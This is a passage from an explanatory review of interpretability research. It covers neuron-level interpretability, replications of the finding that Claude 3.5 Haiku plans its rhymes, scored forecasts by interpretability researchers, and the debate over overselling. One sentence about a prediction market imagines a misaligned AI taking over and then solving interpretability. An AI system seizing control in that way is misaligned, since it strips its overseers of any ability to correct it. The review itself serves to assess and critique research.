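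That last choice is especially important. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron with one use acquires related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The history makes the connection clear, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would probably call the neuron a mixture. If any chain of associations is enough to count two uses as one job, 90% is easy to reach. People also see common themes easily. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons.

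Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the same company, ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only this description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

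The simulation test is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network needs from the neuron. The other test, telling an activating passage from random text, is much easier, and a description that is far too broad could still do well on it. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Within three weeks, outside researchers had tested the first of these results on 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Goodfire had tested, the share was 12%, including the neurons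 that are active for every token. So the original measurement was roughly right, but no person could read an explanation of a single token that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons.

A full account of one behaviour may need far fewer neurons than that. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. This removes one of the practical arguments for training an SAE before looking for a circuit.

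*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, interprets neurons by what they add to the model's output instead of by what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both on a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and on one about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and its automatic label doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

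The 99% figure means that a neuron rarely does two unrelated things at the same moment, not that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1 seemed confusing because it responded to different things in different images, and a neuron like that could still pass Shone and Dunlap's test. But their result does show that some of the confusion came from labelling neurons by their inputs alone.

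In practical use, neurons compete with the same methods as SAEs do. In Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

The two sides may partly be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in the neurons because the interference would create too much noise. But Linsefors does expect something like it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, and Korznikov and colleagues did the same for Gemma. The residual stream has no neurons, so finding that neurons are easy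 to interpret would not show that the residual stream is too.

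## Whether language models plan their rhymes

A language model writes one token at a time. It could improvise a rhyming line, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads up to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, plans its rhymes. They used attribution graphs, which link features like those of a sparse autoencoder into a diagram of causes and effects.

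### How attribution graphs work

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE, it uses only a few features at a time, but it learns to do the job of the network's neurons, reading what goes into a layer of them and predicting what comes out. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
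2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons, which gives them a *replacement model*.
3. For one particular prompt, they add back everything the transcoder got wrong, as *error nodes*. They also freeze each attention head's pattern as it was in the real model.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them. A feature with a strength of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input.
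5. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
6. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups and label them.
7. They suppress or strengthen these groups in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also used the method to find lookup features for addition.

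The last step is essential because the error nodes make the graph's output match the model's exactly, even if the mechanism it shows is wrong. Without error nodes, on prompts where a smaller research model was right but not very confident, the best transcoder matched that model's next token only about half the time. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why a head attends to one word rather than another.

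### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but they found features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", that were active before it had written any of the second line. When they traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph, important parts of the graph were on the newline token that ends the first line. Features there for the sound of "grab it" fed the features for both candidates.

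The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, which made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. In another experiment, they suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at each position in turn. This affected the final word only at the newline.

Haiku's chosen word also seemed to influence the words leading up to it. The graph for "like", in the middle of the line, included the same "rabbit" features, which promoted the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit".

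Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A line that had read "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If every poem received both words, 70% is 35 of 50 lines, with a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. One of the published examples ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", and it isn't clear whether such near misses counted toward the 70%.

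The 70% measures how often a word that researchers put on the newline controls the ending, not how often Haiku plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues give a better figure for that in a note, which says they found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that Haiku may not always plan.

The researchers were similarly open about the limits of the method as a whole. Attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what they found satisfying. The paper presents only successes, which they call "existence proofs" from a biased sample. They had not preregistered their hypotheses. They suspected that similar mechanisms exist beyond their examples but said they could not guarantee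 it, and they listed the effect of model size on planning as an open question.

### Three claims in one experiment

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku, so they have looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. One early attempt reproduced the original paper's most striking graph but not its finding.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the test of injecting a word at each position, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word, which should have rhymed with "about". Injecting "around" at the last token of the prompt raised that word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46%, and injecting it anywhere else did nothing. At the last token, the model is about to write the rhyme and has nothing left to plan, although the pattern looks just like the result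 for Haiku. Jacopin first described this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but corrected the claim in July 2026.

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin therefore split the original finding into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

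The first claim is compatible with improvisation, because pushing the model towards a word at the moment it chooses one makes that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. The evidence of planning comes from the other two claims.

Jacopin tested all three on seven combinations of model and transcoder, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The first claim held in every combination. Of 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected word, 247 showed a detectable effect, and it was always strongest at the last token of the prompt. But the injected word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, although it was far smaller. A single sharp peak is therefore better evidence of where the output is easy to influence than of where the model makes its decision.

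The second and third claims failed to replicate. For a fairer test, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline, so the model had to write the whole last line, and collected 8,640 lines from four combinations. In Gemma, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases but hardly changed the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

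On Jacopin's preregistered measure, the number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38, which seemed to show a small effect. But some of these lines just repeated the injected word, and among lines that didn't contain it, the number fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin chose this second count after seeing the data, but both counts are tiny compared with the 70% reported for Haiku.

These experiments may have used the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a word that Haiku had written. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and instead picked features based on which words they make more likely. This method tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately, and these might be useless for changing a plan.

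Activation patching avoids the problem because it doesn't use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied all the activity at the newline, in every layer, from one poem to the other. If Gemma 2 2B stored its planned rhyme there, the last line should have taken on the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines.

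This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't use the newline to carry its rhyme. The model could still have a plan that depends on another position, most obviously the word that the new line has to rhyme with.

### The last word and the newline

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, compared these two positions in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each pair of families, they calculated the average difference in the model's activity at one position, then added 1.5 times this difference at the same position in a new couplet.

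Intervening at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one, although the weakest rhymers fell short of their normal rate. Intervening at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a similar result with different methods. They first trained probes on a model's activity at one position to predict the rhyming word it would write later. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in the small ones, a probe on the newline predicted the word clearly better than a probe on the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, the newline probe was clearly better at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

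They then used patching to check whether the models used this information. They copied the activity at one position, in every layer, from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the models switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
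| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can detect the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it there has almost no effect. Someone who had only run the probes would probably have concluded that these models plan at the newline, as Haiku appears to.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the last word changes the rhyme in early layers, but from about layer 30 the patch works at the newline instead. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads do most of the copying from the last word to the newline. They used only five pairs of couplets, so their percentages are imprecise. But they found the same pattern with a larger set of prompts and a method like Maar's, and the two studies agree about this model.

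Jacopin suggests that the small models may differ from Haiku because of their size, which is plausible for models that small. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B makes substantial use of the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization might also matter, since Gemma-3 reads the comma and the newline as two tokens while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. But separate tokens aren't enough on their own, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also have them and show no effect.

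### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Changing a model's activity at the last word of the first line doesn't by itself show whether the model plans its rhyme or improvises. A model that improvises could also use the activity at that word, but only once it reaches the end of the next line. Changing that activity would then change the rhyme even though the model never planned it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two requirements for planning. In *forward planning*, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, in which the evidence for backward planning was the change from "like a starving" to wording that suited "habit".

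They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 985 first lines. At the end of each line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The two largest models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

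Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by removing the last word from the original lines and from the new lines, which the models had written while the intervention pushed them towards a new rhyme. If a model had been writing towards the new rhyme, its new line should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. But with the intervention still on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Without the intervention, they finished the new lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning, although the larger models' results pointed slightly towards it. The test might have missed a weak effect, because the intervention pushes so hard towards the new rhyme that the words before it may hardly matter.

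Their attribution graphs suggest how the models rhyme without planning. Partway through the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model instead had active features for a particular word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night".

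The same models do plan over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest of the five correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Strengthening the features for the upcoming noun made "an" more likely.

Maar and colleagues tested backward planning differently and found it even in models with about a billion weights. They took the second line of a couplet, deleted its last word, and asked the model to complete it without showing it the first line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit a planned rhyme, those words should still suggest that rhyme. All 23 models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. One line originally ended "where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered the model towards "-ight",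 it ended "bathed in a golden light".

A model that improvises might also pass this test. If it wrote without a plan and ended the line as soon as a rhyming word fit, its lines would stop where such a word is likely, and it would tend to choose that word again without seeing the first line. The examples in which the wording changes in the middle of the line are harder to explain this way. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the information at the end of the first line and carried 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on these mid-line words.

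The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", but they count any result above chance as planning. Hanna and Ameisen looked for new wording that clearly helps the new rhyme. Both results could be right if the rhyme slightly influences the whole line in most models and strongly influences only the words near the end.

In an earlier study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried the carrot couplet on a small model, Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for SAE features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next word, change the wording in between and remove the later word. No feature met all these conditions, and the ones that promoted "habit" mattered only at the end. This was only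 one poem, and features may miss part of what a model does. But the same method did find planning in some of the model's computer code, so the conditions can be met.

### How far the claim about Haiku extends

Maar's experiments on a wide range of models support the claim that the end of the first line contains information that determines the rhyme, and that changing this information changes the rhyme. This part of the original claim generalises best, but it is the weakest part, because it would also be true of a model that looks back at the end of the first line instead of planning ahead.

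The newline has the same role in two Gemma models, but not in most of the others. Open models show little sign of the most interesting part, which is choosing a specific word in advance that shapes a whole line. In Qwen3, the features at the end of the first line mostly represent a sound rather than a word like "rabbit".

None of this refutes the claim about Haiku, which nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test. The claim is probably right for the carrot couplet. Suppressing the planned word, injecting another, and tracing a word in the middle of the line all gave the result expected if Haiku plans ahead. The evidence that Haiku usually writes poetry this way is weaker, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

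Lindsey and colleagues anticipated most of this in the original paper's caveats. They called their cases existence proofs, and asked whether the mechanisms would appear in other models and how they would change with model size. A reader who expected every language model to choose its rhymes at the newline went beyond what they claimed.

Their caution was less useful to anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. They didn't report how strongly they had steered the model, and Jacopin found that the best strength varied 25-fold between combinations of model and transcoder. They also didn't give a probability that the finding would hold elsewhere, or say which part of it would have to hold. They suspected that "similar mechanisms" exist in other cases, which was right if they meant that the rhyme depends on information at the end of the first line, but mostly wrong if they meant that the model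 represents a planned rhyme at the newline.

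## What researchers said in advance, and how it turned out

Few interpretability researchers have put a probability on a result before getting it. No known study has asked a group of them for such probabilities and scored the answers. The most direct evidence on their calibration is therefore a handful of forecasts, mostly posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

### Predictions about a maze

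In early 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5×5 area at the top right, and the mouse always started at the bottom left. The team wanted to know what the network would do if the cheese was somewhere else, and what inside the network caused that behavior.

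Before publishing their results, the researchers posted a list of questions and asked readers to answer with probabilities. They had also recorded their own predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias, and they promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Some questions were about behaviour, such as whether the mouse is more likely to take cheese that is close to the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Others were about mechanisms, such as whether the network has one goal or several.

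One reader answered nearly all the main questions. Five of those answers can be scored against what the team later reported.

| Claim | Reader's probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network plans towards a single goal | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| It has several goals, active in different contexts | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| It has something weirder than either | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| It combines at least two parts, one seeking the cheese and one the corner | 70% | Yes, roughly | 0.09 |
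| Something that steers the mouse's choices is stored in an obviously interpretable way | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

The Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the first three claims are alternative answers to one question, and the fourth is about nearly the same question, so the score is based on only two or three separate outcomes, which is too few to tell whether the reader was calibrated.

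The outcomes also depend on the team's own judgement. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals", but Turner had expected something like this. In *Unpacking shard theory as hunch question theory and insight*, he had suggested, without giving a probability, that an agent trained on similar mazes might have a separate part for "going right". In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that this expectation misled them for a while. They had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were richer than those two.

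Most of the reader's other answers can't be scored. For example, the reader gave a 60% chance that a simple probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy, but the post doesn't report the probe's accuracy. Another question was whether small edits could send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes. Turner later guessed that editing about 11 of 32,768 activations would work half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right, but he hadn't run the statistics. He also told a reader that the team had no answers to some of the questions, and had included some so that the list wouldn't reveal what the team had found.

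The reader's best forecast, which included no number, was that the mouse would be less likely to go for the cheese the further the cheese was from its usual corner. Turner and colleagues analysed 8,000 mazes and found that this distance was the strongest of the four factors that helped predict the mouse's choice. Together, the four factors predicted the choice correctly in 83.3% of 2,000 new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

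### The team's own predictions

Turner and colleagues had predicted that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the length of the path. This was risky because a network that simply took the quickest route to its reward should be unaffected by straight-line distance in a maze full of walls. They based the prediction on shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals, each activated by situations like those in which it was rewarded. The analysis found the predicted effect, but when they repeated it on another 10,000 runs, straight-line distance no longer helped in some versions of the analysis, while the other main factors held up.

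The researchers also expected the mouse to be less likely to take the cheese when the decision square was further from the top-right corner, but they found the opposite. They wrote that this confused them, and later decided it was probably a statistical artefact. A reader thought the result was predictable, since a mouse further from the corner has more reason to settle for the cheese. This explanation sounds sensible, but the reader gave it after the result was known. If the team hadn't stated its expectation, the finding might have looked obvious to everyone.

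The team had found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers roughly matching the layout of the maze, with high values where the cheese was. The most striking experiment tested Turner's hunch that moving the high values in one of these channels would move the mouse. It often did, but according to the post, he had forgotten "in a fit of passion" to write down a prediction first.

A more systematic test of these channels gave a weaker result. If they carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activity with activity from another maze shouldn't affect the mouse's moves as long as the cheese is in the same place. Over 30 mazes, the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was elsewhere. For eleven other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner thought the difference was a bit smaller than the team's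 account implied, but the team still considered the experiments "pretty good evidence" for it. Since the post gives no prediction of how large the difference should be, it's hard to say whether the account passed the test.

Turner also recorded how confident he was that one of their methods would work elsewhere. The team had computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity in later runs in the same maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

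| Claim about the method | First estimate | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate editing method | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The third claim has come true, at least loosely. Researchers, including Turner, have since steered several language models by adding vectors to their activations. His squared error on this claim is 0.16, 0.42 or 0.12, depending on which date's estimate is scored. The post gives no outcome for the other two claims. Estimates that move by 30 points or more in five days can be reasonable if the evidence is new, but they make it hard to say which estimate represents a researcher's confidence.

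In 2024, Turner claimed credit for the forecast, describing it as 60% confidence that the method would be "a big deal" for language models. The original claim was narrower, and the post left open whether the method would work "well or deeply or reliably". He deserves credit for a good early guess, but readers can check what it covered only because he had published the wording. The team said it would review its predictions in a later post, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

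### Ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a frequent critic of interpretability research, published ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would contain. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month. Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that it contained the first three items but not the other seven.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
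|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the texts that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers change the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Training a model through its SAE features beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Running a model through an SAE removes abilities missing from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
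| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using an SAE to detect unusual inputs without training it to do so | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Making arbitrary edits instead of hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

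The squared errors add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score is 0.022. Casper gave a different figure, −0.74. He added 1 − p for each thing that happened and −p for each thing that didn't, which amounts to subtracting the expected number of events from the actual number:

score = Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The score of −0.74 measures how far the paper fell short of Casper's expectations, which is how he used it. It is a poor measure of calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who gave all ten events a probability of 37.4% would also have scored −0.74, but their Brier score would have been 0.22.

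The shortfall could also easily have been due to chance. Casper's probabilities for the last seven events add up to exactly 1, so he expected one of them to happen. If they were independent, there was a 33% chance that none would. The shortfall also depends on how he judged the sixth event. When a reader asked whether Anthropic's steering experiments counted as a practical task, Casper answered that Anthropic hadn't compared them with other methods. This was fair, since he had mentioned such a comparison in the original forecast. But if he had counted the event as a success, his score would have been +0.26, meaning that the paper had exceeded his expectations.

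Casper's Brier score is excellent, but the questions were fairly easy. He had pointed out that the first three outcomes had happened in earlier research, while most of the others required SAEs to compete with established methods. His forecasts show that he knew what this kind of paper usually contained. They provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic's researchers were calibrated about their features, because those researchers gave no probabilities.

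### A second set and an objection

In October 2024, Casper published eight more forecasts, this time about the next SAE paper from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All eight required SAEs to be competitive with suitable alternatives.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 60% |
| Finding new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% |
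| Detecting unusual inputs | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour clearly absent from the training data | 15% |
| Adjusting a model through its SAE features | 15% |
| Making arbitrary edits | 15% |
| Attacking or training a model by disturbing its SAE features | 10% |
| Making a model resist harmful behaviours absent from the training data | 10% |

Casper had given the first of these only 25% in May. He raised it to 60% even after a paper had disappointed him, because he had since seen other work that he considered promising.

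A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected to all eight predictions, arguing that the team would probably publish as soon as it had one good result from the list, and that its next paper might be about something else entirely. In that case, the eight probabilities should add up to well under 100%, but they added up to 165%. The researcher recommended asking whether each thing would happen by a certain date. Casper replied that expecting 1.65 achievements from the next paper didn't seem too crazy.

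Another reader defended the 165%, arguing that Casper evidently meant the next big paper and that a big paper wouldn't report a negative result. About five months later, DeepMind announced that it was moving away from SAEs after disappointing results. The forecasts did badly if this counts as the next paper, and they may never resolve for DeepMind if it doesn't. Nobody seems to have scored them. If none of the eight predicted events had happened, the Brier score would be 0.066, and the 60% forecast would account for nearly 70% of the total error.

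### Prediction markets

Some people have also bet on questions about interpretability on Manifold, a website that uses play money. One market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was about whether researchers would achieve at least eight of Casper's first ten items within a year, by May 2025, in a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a YES required five of the remaining seven. The market's creator resolved it as NO, presuming that this hadn't happened and inviting anyone to argue otherwise. If the creator was right, researchers achieved between zero and four more items.

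Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) used a list that Neel Nanda had published in December 2022. The market resolved at 14%, because 29 of the 200 problems had a solution or partial work listed beside them, up from 12 in July 2023. This result measured activity and record-keeping more than understanding, since a problem counted if the list mentioned existing work on it, solved or not, and someone could have solved a problem without updating the list.

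In October 2024, a market started by Nanda gave a 63% chance that SAEs or a similar method would beat other methods on a practical task within a year. Casper thought this was surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher figure, but he didn't name one, so nobody can calculate his error.

All these markets, like Casper's forecasts, are about what researchers will achieve. Such a forecast can fail because nobody tried the experiment, the company kept the result private, or another method did better. The outcome of a forecast about how a network works should depend only on the network. The maze questions come much closer to this, although several were about what the team would "conclude", so their outcomes also depended on the team.

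Prediction markets about how networks work have proved hard to design. Manifold's *Is superposition true?* can be settled only by a poll, although its creator listed signs that would favour each answer, such as whether researchers successfully use the assumption or abandon it. A poll measures opinion, and Cammarata's recent criticism of the evidence for superposition might well have changed some votes. A commenter pointed out that, despite its title, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves only once there is a consensus that researchers understand the whole model, and otherwise stays open forever.

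Another market was on whether ambitious interpretability would succeed by 2028. Its creator hadn't considered what to do if a misaligned AI took over and then solved the problem. He decided to count work done with AI assistants, but not a solution found after a takeover.

### Did Anthropic oversell its results?

In the post that scored his ten forecasts, Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling its research. He objected to general statements in its 2024 paper, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which he thought went beyond what a set of hand-picked examples could show. He complained that the paper didn't cite Bolukbasi's work on misleading patterns in BERT, that Anthropic didn't submit its research to peer review, and that its staff promoted each new result in much the same terms. He was starting to wonder whether the work was partly "safety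 washing", research that a company uses more to look responsible than to make its products safe.

Casper's strongest evidence of harm was that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK parliament and US President Joe Biden, in separate letters, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding AI models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack were among those who signed the letter to Biden. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread it, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was false.

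Several readers replied that a16z, not Anthropic, was to blame for this misconception. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, had said publicly that the problem was far from solved, and the 2024 paper discussed its limitations. One reader wrote that a16z had lied to governments and that Anthropic's publicity hadn't misled the firm. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought general statements like the one about interpretable features contributed to the misconception.

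The a16z letters came before the 2024 paper, so they could at most reflect Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer model. Nobody could reasonably have read that work as solving the problem for commercial models. The letters are good evidence of how badly a claim can be distorted once it leaves the field, but not that Anthropic's researchers were overconfident.

Other readers defended the research itself, because nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model and independent researchers couldn't have afforded the experiment. But some who liked the work agreed that people outside Anthropic systematically overrated it, and thought Anthropic could do more to prevent this. One reader who thought the paper hadn't earned the attention it got found that a feature labelled as representing the danger of advanced AI activated only weakly on some texts about exactly this subject. To use such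 features as alarms, people would need to know how often this happens, and the paper measured it only in selected cases.

Anthropic's publicity was one source of enthusiasm for the method, and *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of its popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many excited young researchers he was mentoring.

Casper's suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to assess. A company can believe in its research and also benefit from the publicity, and we can't tell from the lack of comparisons with other methods which mattered more. He was right to complain that the comparisons were missing, and later studies that made them mostly found no advantage for SAEs.

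### Has the field delivered?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems that researchers should study through their overall patterns instead of their smallest parts. They doubted that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, with its terabytes of weights, in a paragraph. They also argued that a simple explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

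Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that caused excitement and later disappointed, including saliency maps, labels for BERT's neurons, and SAEs. They also mention a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers took months to find parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format changed slightly. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it. They also criticise the optimism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nobody will be able to score this forecast, because it gives no probability or clear definition of success.

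Their argument against short explanations of whole models is convincing, but it applies less well to explanations of single behaviours, which can be much simpler than the model. Their list is also somewhat unfair because it includes saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier depends on and aren't mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense. Some findings have also lasted. The circles in networks that do modular addition have survived several reinterpretations, and so have the roles of the main attention heads in the IOI circuit. Hendrycks also has a stake in the alternative they recommend, because he helped develop it. That alternative is representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons.

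Potts (2025) defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He notes that biologists haven't given up on understanding living organisms, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems built by people. He also lists practical benefits. For example, researchers used a new interpretability method in 2013 to design a record-breaking image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in a text, led to better designs for other kinds of language models.

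Some of this defence depends on Potts's generous definition of interpretability, which includes informal analysis of how networks behave, even when researchers rely on intuition and trial and error. By that standard, almost any improvement in AI could count as a success for the field. Including saliency maps similarly gives Hendrycks and Hiscott an extra failure to count, so the two sides are partly judging different bodies of work.

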